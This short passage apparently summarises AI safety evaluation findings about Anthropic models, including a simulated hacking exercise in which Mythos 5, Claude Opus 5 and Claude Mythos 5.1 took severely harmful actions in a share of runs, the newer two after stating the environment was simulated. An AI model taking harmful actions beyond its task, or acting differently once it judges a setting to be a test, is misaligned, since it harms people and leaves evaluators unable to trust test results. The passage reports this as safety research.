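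A model's safety may depend more on what it learns about when to stop than on how consistent it is. Anthropic trained the final version of Mythos 5 without some tasks that reward a model for accepting failure, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31 and 33 percent of runs, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the results don't show how often they would mistake the real internet for a simulation.
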